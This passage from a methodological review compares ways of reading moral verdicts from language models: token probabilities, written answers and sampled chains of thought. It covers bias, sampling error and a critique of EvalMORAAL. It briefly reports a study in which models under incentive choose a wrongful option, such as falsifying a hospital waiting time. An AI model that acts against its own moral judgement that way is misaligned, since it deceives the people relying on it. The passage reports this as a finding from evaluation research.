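All these models are obsolete, and later work supports the 2024 findings only in part. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to a range of models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. They compared label probabilities, the probability of the whole answer (such as "A. Strongly agree") and written answers. Written answers were not consistently more stable than label probabilities when the researchers changed the style of the prompt, but in the Llama and Qwen families they were more stable when the researchers changed the order or labels of the options. The probability of the whole answer was the most stable of the three, and larger models were more stable by all three measures.

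Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families predict how particular people in the United States and Germany would answer political questions. They presented the options as letters or as full text, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed across the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for free written replies, which the same model then classified.

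Another of their methods, which made the model fill in a short data form that allowed only valid options, scored 0.74. The software still picks the answer by comparing the probabilities of the permitted tokens, so the low score of the first-token method can't be a fault of probabilities in general. It seems to matter where in the reply the evaluator reads them, but reading them after a natural-sounding lead-in, "My answer is", raised the score only to 0.32.

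Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents, but say it remains open whether their results apply to tests of the models themselves. They focus on how closely the simulated answers match those of real respondents. Shen and colleagues ask how stable each readout is, whether it changes when the prompt names a country and whether it predicts how the model rates actions. Neither study gives an updated figure to compare with the 66.2%. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate one for its most capable models, because the company doesn't release their log-probabilities.

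### Bias towards a letter or a position

A model may favour option A because of the letter itself or because that option comes first. Shen and colleagues tested these separately, by reversing the order of the answers and by replacing the letters with digits. To see how averaging over the two orders reduces either bias, let $m$ be the model's lean towards "acceptable", as a difference of log-probabilities, and $b$ the pull of the first option. If the two simply add up, the evaluator observes

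$$d_1 = m + b, \qquad d_2 = m - b$$

with "acceptable" listed first and second. The average of the two is $m$, and half their difference is $b$. In the earlier example, where "acceptable" got 0.70 when listed first and 0.40 when listed second, the log-probability differences are 0.85 and −0.41, so $m$ is 0.22 and $b$ is 0.63. The pull of the order is almost three times as strong as the lean, and whenever $b$ is larger than $m$ the verdict from a single order depends on which option the evaluator happened to list first.

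Four options have 24 possible orders, but four of these orders are enough to put every answer in every position once. Random shuffling only balances the positions approximately. Averaging can't recover a model's preference for an answer when the bias is much stronger than the preference, so an evaluator should report the bias $b$ as well as the average.

Another correction method, PriDe, estimates how much a model favours each label in general and removes that preference from the probabilities. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that the written answers of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B were still less biased than the models' PriDe-corrected first-token probabilities. Shi avoids label bias by rewriting multiple-choice items as questions about acceptability and scoring only verdict words instead of letters, though the frequency of those words can still bias the result.

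### What does a stable gap measure?

If a model's token probabilities reliably favor "acceptable" for one act and "unacceptable" for another, that preference might reflect the moral content of the acts, a more general sense of good and bad conduct, or just the presence of a word like "morally" in the prompt. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations.

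The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Some pairs differ morally, some differ by another norm (prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence), and some describe things that are simply good or bad, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They gave 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each phrase followed by either "is morally" or "is". A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive words minus that of 14 negative ones. The gap for a pair is the better phrase's score minus the worse one's, so it can be at most 2.

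| Kind of pair | Median gap with "morally" | Median gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Other norms | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Descriptive | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Without the cue word "morally", the models separated good from bad harvests almost as strongly as kind from cruel acts. Adding the word increased the gap for moral pairs by about 40% and reduced it for descriptive pairs by about the same proportion, partly because it makes all the verdict words more likely after a moral phrase. An evaluator who compared two sets of stories, only one of which used the word, could mistake its effect for a difference in the model's moral judgement.

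Liga and colleagues also examined the models' attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens. In each model they took ten heads that an earlier search had linked to moral answers. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00 with "morally" and 0.90 without). The models did have information about the type of norm, but their verdicts didn't depend on it much. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they picked the annotators' category for 81 to 92% of the prompts. A stable gap is therefore good evidence that a model rates one act above another, but weaker evidence that the rating is specifically moral.

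In another test, they presented the two versions of a pair as Option A and Option B, ended the prompt with "I choose Option" and compared the two letters. The models chose the better version in a median of 90% of pairs, and disabling the ten heads reduced this preference by a median of 24% on moral pairs. As a control, they asked which option contained a given word. Disabling the same heads then had about as little effect as disabling random ones (6 to 7% against 5 to 6%), so the heads contributed to the evaluation, not just to naming a letter. However, only 6 of the 14 models relied on these heads for moral choices more than on any random set the researchers tried. Letters and verdict words may therefore draw on partly different processes in the same model, and an evaluator shouldn't assume they are interchangeable.

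These results describe how models complete a sentence. The researchers gave even the instruction-tuned models plain text without their usual chat format, and didn't study free written judgements. So far, there is only weak evidence linking token probabilities to what a model favours in practice. Shen and colleagues measured models' values with three methods, and the values from each method mostly had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 with the same model's ratings of concrete actions.

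### The case for probabilities

Written answers also have drawbacks. A person or program has to decide which verdict a reply expresses, and in *My Answer is C* simple string matching got this right for only 55% of replies. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), in which models rate statements from 0 to 5, reports that reading the digit probabilities almost eliminated parsing failures and made repeated queries unnecessary. Wasson and colleagues add that the same prompt returns the same probabilities every time, whereas psychologists can only estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials.

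Probabilities are also the natural measure for base models, which may not answer a question at all. Liga and colleagues scored 400 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset this way. The typical model scored a randomly chosen acceptable scenario above a randomly chosen unacceptable one about 90% of the time. Very small probabilities are a poor guide to what a chat model will write, but they can still rank acts. When the prompt was only a phrase followed by "is", the verdict words received 2 to 3% of the probability, yet the models still leaned towards the positive words for the better version in 94 to 97% of pairs.

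Probabilities also have the advantage of showing degrees of preference. In Shi's data, "acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 for 59% of the examples, and log-probabilities can still distinguish between those. It is less certain how much these degrees mean. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that instruction-tuned models put most of their probability on a single survey option, and did so more than their base versions in every model family they could compare. A probability of 0.98 may therefore reflect the model's training more than how clear the moral case is.

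### Checks before trusting a probability readout

The easiest check is to add up the probabilities of the labels. If a reply that opens with a label always means that label, then the share of written replies that say "acceptable" must lie between $P(A)$ and $1 - P(B)$. With label probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, that share is between 0.60 and 0.65, so most written replies must say "acceptable". The chat model above had label probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, so its share could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.98, which is too wide a range to show which verdict it writes more often.

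If a provider returns only the 20 most probable tokens, a label may be missing. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives each missing option an equal share of the leftover probability, capped at the smallest probability among the labels that did appear. If no label appears, all options get the same value. Suppose A has a probability of 0.004, B is missing and 0.02 is left over. B then also gets 0.004, and the model looks evenly split between them. It is safer to count such questions as missing data. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral fables, reports that GPT-4o's labels were consistently in the top 20, but this means little by itself, because the twentieth token can have a negligible probability.

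The evaluator also has to look up the right token. Many tokenisers treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two versions of the letter tokens could change more than half of a model's answers. Adding the two probabilities avoids having to choose between the versions.

The most informative check is to let the model reply in full to a sample of the questions, with the same prompt, and compare each answer with the label that had the highest probability. Refusals should count as a separate answer. If 20 of 200 answers don't match, the estimated mismatch rate is 10%, give or take about 4 points. Checking only the first token the model writes is not enough, because at a temperature of zero, if that token is a label, it is always the most probable one.

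The remaining checks vary the prompt. Reversing the options and changing their labels exposes any bias toward a particular position or letter. Removing "morally" or replacing it with "socially" shows how much of the gap comes from that word. The evaluator can also use Liga and colleagues' control question, which asks which option contains a particular word. If a model often gets this wrong, it can't reliably connect letters to answers, and its letter probabilities shouldn't count as moral judgements.

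## How is a verdict obtained through written reasoning, and what makes a comparison fair?

To obtain a reasoned verdict, an evaluator has the model write a chain of thought and then finds the verdict in the text that follows. The result depends on how the evaluator asks for the reasoning, how many chains the model writes and how the evaluator combines their verdicts. Comparing a reasoned verdict with a first-token probability is difficult because the two usually differ in more than whether the model reasons before answering.

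### Ways to ask for reasoning

The simplest protocol is to tell the model to think step by step and then answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) applies it to trolley problems, where saving some people means letting others die. It records each reply as a pair $(R, D)$, where $R$ is the reasoning, divided into rationales such as "saving the vulnerable", and $D$ is the decision, which may be that the model made no choice. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) asked 12 models with downloadable weights for only a label in one version of each question, and for free reasoning and then a label in the other.

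Other evaluators prescribe the reasoning steps. Mohammadi and colleagues tell the model to recall the main norms about a topic in a country, reason about whether the behaviour is acceptable in that culture, and finish with "SCORE =" and a number from −1 to 1. This makes replies easier to compare and parse, but the steps also influence the model's judgement. A model that has just recalled a country's norms will probably rely on them more than one left to reason freely, so a better score could come from the reminder rather than from the reasoning itself.

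Thinking mode can add reasoning without changing the prompt. Madur capped Claude's reasoning at 1,024 tokens, raised the effort setting from "none" to "medium" for OpenAI's models and from "minimal" to "low" for Google's Gemini, and switched reasoning on or off for DeepSeek and Qwen. Gemini still reasons a little at "minimal", so its baseline isn't quite a direct answer.

A prompt that asks for a label followed by a justification also produces a direct answer, because the model predicts each token from the text before it and nothing it writes after the verdict can affect the verdict. Madur's prompt asks for the verdict first and then two or three sentences of reasoning, so with thinking mode off, the model judges before it has written any reasoning. The template in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for reasoning steps, then the answer, then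 a justification, so only the steps can affect the answer. It also helps to read some of the replies, because a model told to reason first may still open with "This was unacceptable" and spend the rest of its reasoning defending that.

### Finding the verdict in the text

A chain of thought often mentions verdicts that the model doesn't adopt. If the haircut reasoning includes "some would call this unacceptable", a program that searches for the first verdict word will get the wrong answer. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that rate other models' work on images, notes that a search for a score from 1 to 5 can similarly pick up the 2 in "Step 2". The study's program first looks for "Score:", then for a digit near the word "score" or "rating", and if both fail, it takes the last suitable digit in the reply. The researchers checked 300 outputs by hand and found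 no errors.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a study of whether models act against their own moral judgement, used a more cautious parser. It tries a fixed series of rules and leaves a reply unparsed if the reply hedges or mentions two options without choosing between them. On 200 real replies from the main set of scenarios, the parser agreed with each of two language-model judges at least 99% of the time.

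Some replies stop before they reach a verdict. Mohammadi and colleagues allowed 150 tokens per reply and set generation to stop at a blank line, so a reply with a blank line between reasoning steps would be cut off before it gave a score. Reblitz-Richardson allowed 512 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B finished its reasoning within that limit in 90% of runs, but Ai2's OLMo-3 7B finished in only 8%. Discarding unfinished replies would have left a small sample of OLMo-3's shortest arguments, which may well come from its easiest cases.

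Reblitz-Richardson instead added "Answer:" to whatever the model had written and looked up the probabilities of the option letters. No run has to be discarded this way, but for OLMo-3 the method mostly measures which option the model was leaning towards before it finished reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson also gave the model 2,048 tokens in 16 of the scenarios, and in 12 of these its decision matched the answer it had earlier been forced to give.

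The evaluator also has to decide how to treat replies that contain no verdict. Suppose a model answers "acceptable" 54 times out of 100, "unacceptable" 26 times and refuses 20 times. Leaving out the refusals, as Madur did with the 1.2% of calls that failed, gives "acceptable" a share of 67.5%. Shen and colleagues divide an invalid reply equally among the options, which would give 64%. If refusal counts as a separate answer, the share is 54%. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) excludes replies without an answer from its accuracy figures but also reports how often extraction succeeded, so readers can see how many replies are missing.

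### The probability of a verdict over many chains

A model can write many different chains of thought in response to the same question. The probability that it ends with verdict $v$ is a sum over all of them:

$$P(v \mid x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\, P(v \mid x, c)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes chain $c$, and $P(v \mid x, c)$ is the probability of the verdict once that chain is in place. Suppose there are only three possible chains:

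| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability of "permissible" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lie spared her feelings | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Friends owe each other honesty | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Both points matter | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.63. If the only other verdict is "impermissible", its probability is 0.37.

An evaluator who samples one chain of reasoning and one verdict will report "permissible" 63% of the time and "impermissible" 37% of the time, and neither report will show that the other answer was likely. If the evaluator instead looks up the probability after a single chain, the result will be 0.9, 0.2 or 0.6, depending on which chain the model wrote.

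Self-consistency means sampling several chains and combining their verdicts. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) describes the usual version, a majority vote. If 63% of chains end in "permissible", the majority of five samples is "permissible" about 73% of the time, and the majority of 25 samples about 91%. With enough samples the vote is practically always "permissible", so it identifies the model's more common verdict well but hides the 37% of chains that disagree. Reporting the share of votes keeps that information. On a rating scale, the majority vote and the average can differ a lot. For example, ratings of 2, 2, 2, 6 and 6 give a vote of 2 and an average of 3.6.

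The evaluator can also average the verdict probabilities that follow each chain. This average also approaches 0.63, but it needs fewer chains than counting verdicts because it removes the randomness of sampling a verdict. In the example, the standard error with five chains is 0.14 when averaging probabilities and 0.22 when counting verdicts. The advantage is small when each chain nearly settles the verdict, as often happens, because the probabilities are then close to 0 or 1.

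A common shortcut is to take the most probable verdict after each chain. The first and third chains then always count as "permissible", and the share becomes 0.7 instead of 0.63.

None of these figures is the probability of a direct answer, which the model predicts without a reasoning chain. That probability could be 0.40 or 0.95 and still be consistent with the table.

### How many samples, and at what temperature?

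Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of error in a model's average score. Some of it comes from which questions are in the test, and some from the randomness of the replies. With $n$ questions and $K$ replies to each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{E}[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is now the variance of the true scores across questions and $\text{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variance of a single reply. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two replies per question then reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. Even unlimited sampling can't reduce it by more than two thirds. After a few replies per question, it is usually better to add questions.

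When a model answers in its first token without reasoning, using that token's probabilities removes the variance from sampling replies. Some variance remains if the model reasons first, because the probabilities of its final answer depend on which reasoning it wrote.

Setting the temperature to zero also makes replies more repeatable, but Miller advises against it because it can change the score. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to 1. The average score is 0.67 at a temperature of 1. At zero, the model gets every question right where that chance is above one half and every question wrong where it is below, so the average rises to 0.75. For reasoned verdicts, a lower temperature also changes which chains of reasoning the model writes. Some providers don't let the evaluator choose the temperature. Madur used zero for Gemini, DeepSeek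 and Qwen but had to leave Claude at its default because Anthropic's thinking mode doesn't accept zero.

Repeated samples should also be independent. Reblitz-Richardson found that the software had reused the same sequence of random numbers for every scenario. Allowing for this widened the confidence intervals by 10 to 48% and changed three of the study's conclusions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, tested seven models with and without thinking and ran each model through ten separate sessions per condition. The researchers cleared the conversation between sessions but kept it within each one, as a human participant would remember earlier questions. Answers within a session can influence each other, so the independent unit is the session.

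### Two choices and four cells

Whether the model reasons and how the evaluator reads its verdict are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

| | Read by probability | Read from text |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Probabilities of the labels at the start of the reply | The label the model writes |
| Reasoning first | Probabilities of the labels where the verdict comes, after the chain | The verdict the model states after the chain |

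When a model replies with a single letter and no reasoning, its written answer is closely related to its token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a sampled yes or no as a one-bit reduction of the probability behind it. *MORABLES* reports that, at a temperature of zero, the first written token and the option probabilities give equivalent results.

To fill the lower left cell, the evaluator needs the answer probabilities after the model has reasoned. In *On-Policy Consistency Training*, the model first writes up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and the software then looks up the log-probability of each answer letter with that reasoning in place. This is easy with downloadable weights, but OpenAI's current models don't return log-probabilities with reasoning on. Forcing the model to answer at a set position can also change its answer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson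 found that the forced letter matched the model's own sampled answer only 77% of the time, even with the amount of reasoning matched.

A model can answer with or without written reasoning, and its verdict can be read from token probabilities or from text. Many comparisons test only two of these four combinations. Chakraborty and colleagues vary the reasoning and read both answers from text, so they can attribute a difference to the prompt for reasoning. EvalMORAAL changes both the reasoning and the readout, comparing token probabilities obtained without reasoning to scores written after reasoning. If the written scores match people's judgements better, the cause could be the reasoning, the readout or the combination.

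### A study with all four cells

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, filled all four cells, though on a task that is only similar to moral judgement. Four models scored pairs of chatbot replies, and the researchers checked whether the reply that people preferred got the higher score. Each model rated the replies separately from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. The text readout took the most probable score, and the probability readout took the expected value. A tie counted as half correct. These are the percentages on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs:

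| Model | Text, reasoning | Text, no reasoning | Probability, reasoning | Probability, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points when the researchers read the verdict from the text, and lowered it by 0.6 when they used probabilities. An evaluator who had only the probability score without reasoning (88.0) and the text score with reasoning (85.1) might attribute the whole 2.9-point difference to reasoning, although most of it came from the change in how the verdict was read.

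Reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 2.6 points with one readout and 6.6 with the other, so the size of the effect depends on the readout. The researchers suggest that the smaller models lost accuracy because reasoning narrowed their answer distributions, which left less information to average.

Ties explain most of the advantage of probabilities. Without reasoning, Llama gave both replies the same written score in 35% of pairs, and the averages computed from probabilities picked the preferred reply in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, using the averages to break ties adds 6.7 points, nearly all of the 7.1-point gap. A moral test that asks for "acceptable" or "unacceptable" has no such ties, so probabilities would probably help less there. They might help as much on a moral rating scale.

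The effect of reasoning also depended on the format of the question. Reasoning usually helped when the models saw both replies together and picked one. On MT-Bench, a second dataset, Prometheus 2 scored 75.4% with reasoning and 33.4% without it, using probabilities in both cases. The study read probabilities after only one chain per question, which corresponds to the 0.9 in the earlier example rather than the 0.63. It didn't test whether averaging over several chains would recover the performance lost with reasoning.

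Reblitz-Richardson's study is closer to moral judgement and provides results for three cells. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can earn a bonus and save jobs by entering a false waiting time. The researcher asked OLMo-3 to take the administrator's role and answer with only a letter. Without reasoning, token probabilities and sampled replies gave nearly the same result. Across the 136 scenarios selected because pressure like this affected the model's choices, the wrongful option had an average probability of 0.436, and the model chose it in 44.4% of sampled replies.

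Letting a model reason before only one of two answers can also distort the comparison between them. In the same study, OLMo-3 reasoned before judging which option was right, but not before choosing as the administrator. Even in versions of the scenarios with the incentive removed, the wrongful option got 0.12 more probability in the choice than in the judgement. When the model gave both answers as single letters, the difference was 0.055. About half of the apparent gap between acting and judging therefore seems to come from the uneven use of reasoning.

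### What to hold constant

The main test of reasoning should change only whether the model reasons. That means controlling at least the following:

- The question should have the same wording, apart from the instruction to reason. A prompt that also casts the model as a moral philosopher or names the relevant values tests those additions as well.
- The answer scale should be the same. A choice between two words and a rating from 1 to 7 can give different results even if the reasoning is identical.
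- Each condition should use the same number of samples and the same rule for combining them. Suppose a model's scores contain equal amounts of signal and random noise. One score then has a correlation of 0.71 with the signal, and an average of five has a correlation of 0.91. Comparing one direct answer with five averaged chains would credit reasoning with the benefit of averaging.
- The model version should be fixed, because a provider can update the model behind a name. Temperature belongs with it where the provider allows a choice.
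- Refusals, unparsed replies and truncated replies need the same treatment in both conditions, with the number of each reported.

Length is harder to control, because reasoning also adds text between the question and the answer. Reblitz-Richardson used a filler task in which the model restated the situation in detail, without evaluating it, with the same token budget. For Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning about what was at stake lowered the probability of the wrongful option by 0.35 more than the filler did. For OLMo-3, the difference was 0.077. Adding a sentence that named the relevant norm to OLMo-3's filler produced about a third of that difference, so part of the apparent effect of reasoning may have come from reminding the model of the norm.

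Since both conditions use the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question. Miller recommends the same when two models answer the same questions, because their scores tend to be correlated. If two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. Reporting the changes in each direction also helps. If reasoning corrects ten verdicts out of 100 and makes another ten wrong, accuracy stays the same, but a fifth of the verdicts have changed.

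### What each method costs

A direct answer can take one call and one output token, or two calls if the evaluator reverses the options. Written reasoning multiplies the tokens and usually the calls. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per example for Llama 3.3 70B on the ETHICS dataset:

| Prompt | Tokens per example |
|---|---|
| Question only | 158 |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 496 |
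| Make a plan, then solve | 767 |
| Answer, then self-correct | 4,015 |

Token use varied about 25-fold across prompts, and in thinking mode it varies even more between models. In Madur's study, the average number of reasoning tokens per call was 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 84 for GPT-5.5, 532 for Gemini 3 Flash, 912 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

Repeated sampling multiplies these figures. Mohammadi and colleagues collected five reasoning chains from each of 20 models for each of 1,357 country–topic pairs, or 135,700 chains in total. At 150 tokens each, these chains contain at most about 20 million output tokens. The same number of chains at Qwen3.5's average length would contain about 358 million.

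The methods differ most in how much computation they need to give a precise probability. One call gives the exact first-token probability of a direct answer. With written reasoning, an evaluator would need about 93 chains to estimate the 0.63 in the worked example with a standard error of 0.05 by counting verdicts, or 37 by averaging the probabilities after each chain. At DeepSeek's average chain length, that is roughly 85,000 or 34,000 reasoning tokens per question.

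Filling all four cells takes little more computation than filling two, if the model returns log-probabilities throughout. The call that produces a direct answer can also return the label probabilities, and each chain of thought can provide both a written verdict and the label probabilities at the point where the model states that verdict.

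## Which method comes closer to public moral opinion in surveys?

In EvalMORAAL, Mohammadi and colleagues compared 20 models with two international surveys. For every model and on both surveys, scores given after written reasoning correlated better with public opinion than scores from token probabilities. Because the two kinds of score also differ in wording, scale and sampling, this result doesn't establish the researchers' interpretation that reasoning improves the models' judgement. Earlier studies suggest that such differences can change a correlation by more than reasoning appeared to.

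### Earlier studies

The probability score goes back to Ramezani and Xu (2023), who tested in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* whether models trained mainly on English text know how moral norms differ between countries. They completed sentences such as "In Germany getting a divorce is" with five opposed pairs of endings and compared the log-probabilities of the last token:

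$$MS = \log \frac{P(s^+_T \mid s^+_{<T})}{P(s^-_T \mid s^-_{<T})}$$

Here $s^+$ is the sentence with the approving ending, $s^-$ is the sentence with the disapproving one, and $T$ marks the last token of each. The moral score is the average over the five pairs.

With "right" and "wrong", the formula compares how predictable the two verdict words are. But "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" end in the same word, so for this pair it compares how predictable "justifiable" is after "always" and after "never", rather than how predictable "always" and "never" are, which are the words that carry the verdict.

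Ramezani and Xu also gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions with three degrees of acceptability and averaged five answers to each. Neither method involved written reasoning. On the World Values Survey (WVS), probabilities did slightly better than the multiple-choice answers, with a correlation of 0.411 against 0.352. On the Pew survey, the multiple-choice answers did much better, at 0.657 against 0.503. The surveys' answer formats may explain the reversal, since Pew offered three options (morally acceptable, morally unacceptable and not a moral issue), while the WVS used a scale from 1 to 10.

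Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, applied log-probability scoring to a wider range of models. They couldn't get log-probabilities for OpenAI's chat models, so they asked these for a single number from −1 (always wrong) to +1 (always justifiable). Results from the two studies include:

| Model | Method | WVS | Pew |
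|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Log-probabilities | 0.411 | 0.503 |
| GPT-3 | Multiple choice | 0.352 | 0.657 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Log-probabilities | 0.440 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Log-probabilities | 0.036 | −0.038 |
| Llama 2 70B | Log-probabilities | −0.329 | −0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Single number | 0.504 | 0.618 |

The readout for Llama 2 70B probably picked up something about the sentences other than their moral content. If it did measure the model's moral judgements, the correlation of −0.602 would mean that the model tends to approve of what the public condemns.

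The results for GPT-2 Large also suggest that the readout affects the correlations. Ramezani and Xu report correlations of 0.207 on the WVS and 0.468 on Pew for this model, while *Exploring Cultural Variations* reports 0.007 and −0.256. Ramezani and Xu scored only the last token and used the template "In [country] [topic] is", after finding that "People in [country] believe [topic] is" gave substantially worse results. The later study used both templates and scored the whole sentence.

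### How EvalMORAAL scores a model

EvalMORAAL first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in May 2026. It covers 19 topics in 55 countries from the WVS and 8 topics in 39 countries from Pew, for a total of 1,357 country–topic combinations. Each model gets two scores for every combination.

For the probability score, the researchers used the same two templates as in *Exploring Cultural Variations*, with five opposed pairs of endings, such as "right" and "wrong" or "acceptable" and "unacceptable". That makes ten comparisons for each topic in each country. They averaged the log-probability differences into a single number $\Delta$ and rescaled it separately for each model:

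$$s^{\text{LP}} = 2 \cdot \frac{\Delta - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}} - 1$$

The minimum and maximum come from all of that model's country–topic combinations, so its most disapproving result becomes −1 and its most approving one +1. If $\Delta$ runs from −4 to 1, for example, a case where the model leans neither way ($\Delta = 0$) gets a score of 0.6. The sign of the final score therefore doesn't show which verdict the model favours. Rescaling doesn't change the correlation.

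For the reasoned score, the model describes the country's norms, writes out its reasoning and then gives a number. A system message (a standing instruction placed before the question) assigns it the role of a moral philosopher analysing cultural values. The researchers sampled five replies at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the numbers.

### The results

The reasoned score beat the probability score by an average of 0.098 on the WVS and 0.168 on Pew. These are the correlations for six of the models and the averages for all 20:

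| Model | WVS: probability | WVS: reasoned | Pew: probability | Pew: reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.821 | 0.903 | 0.765 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.880 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.685 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.661 | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.696 | 0.549 | 0.872 |
| o1-mini | 0.580 | 0.666 | 0.568 | 0.839 |
| Average of 20 models | 0.672 | 0.770 | 0.644 | 0.811 |

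All the models date from before 2026, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

On the WVS, the gains were similar across models, from 0.081 to 0.119, and the models' order hardly changed. On Pew, they ranged from 0.053 for Mistral 7B to 0.323 for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen ranks 19th of the 20 models on Pew by probabilities and fourth by reasoned scores, so a researcher choosing a model for its agreement with public opinion would reach opposite conclusions about it depending on the method.

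An earlier version of the paper listed Pew gains of only 0.082 to 0.119. Those figures did not match the correlations printed beside them, but the revised ones do.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which is trained to reason before it replies, came last on the WVS. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that it may overthink questions that need only simple cultural pattern matching. But o1-mini also had the lowest WVS correlation when they used probabilities, and its gain of 0.086 was close to the average, so the reasoning that the prompt requested doesn't seem to explain its last place. The comparison is also hard to interpret for this model because it reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to.

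### Does reasoning cause the gain?

The researchers acknowledge limitations in the survey data, the use of English prompts and the models they used as judges. They do not mention the objections raised here, which concern the comparison between the two scores.

The main problem is that no model gave a numerical rating without reasoning, so the reasoning and the readout always change together. Switching GPT-3 from probabilities to written answers, without reasoning, raised its correlation on Pew by 0.154, nearly as much as EvalMORAAL's average gain of 0.168 on Pew. On the WVS, the same switch lowered GPT-3's correlation by 0.059, so a change of readout could also hide part of a real benefit from reasoning.

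It is risky to fill the gap by comparing GPT-4o's single-number ratings in *Exploring Cultural Variations* with its results in EvalMORAAL, because the two studies report very different correlations for the same model and method. Using log-probabilities, Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.036 on the WVS in the first study and 0.661 in the second. On Pew, the correlations are −0.038 and 0.591. GPT-4o's correlation on the WVS is 0.504 in the first study, where it gave a number without being asked to reason, and 0.890 in the second. The difference of 0.386 may therefore not be due to reasoning alone.

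Both studies coded the Pew answers the same way, so that difference must come from how they scored the model. They used the same two templates and three of the same five pairs of endings, and it isn't clear what else differed. The difference of more than 0.6 between the two versions of the probability score is several times larger than the average gain from adding reasoning.

#### Wording

The reasoning prompt asks what is acceptable in the country's culture, while one of the two sentence templates can be read as a moral claim. Recalling the local norms first may also lead the model to use facts about public opinion that it otherwise would not.

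Some of those facts could come from the surveys themselves. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, although the scores and country rankings it generated didn't match the real data. Later models have had more opportunity to learn the results, and a prompt that has them recall norms first would help them use what they learned. This would improve their survey predictions, but more through recall than through moral reasoning.

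#### Scale

Survey averages and the models' written ratings both run from −1 to 1, while log-probability differences have no fixed limits. The Pearson correlation used here measures how closely two sets of numbers fit a straight-line relationship, so a difference in scale can lower it even when both sets rank the topics the same way.

Suppose four topics have survey averages of −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and a model's log-probability differences are −8, −2, −1 and −0.5. Both sets of numbers put the topics in the same order, but their correlation is only 0.87, because the −8 lies far from the other three. If the model instead wrote −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the correlation would be 1. The gain of 0.13 would come entirely from the scale. Rescaling the log-probability differences to run from −1 to 1 would not change the correlation, since it keeps their relative distances. A rank correlation, which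 uses only the order, would be 1 in both cases.

#### Sampling

Averaging five replies also has a large effect. EvalMORAAL gives the variance among the five scores for the same question as 0.12 on average. If a model's underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, their variance is 0.25. A single reply then has a total variance of 0.37, and an average of five has 0.274. The correlation with the survey falls in proportion to the square root of the share that isn't noise, so using one reply instead of five would multiply it by

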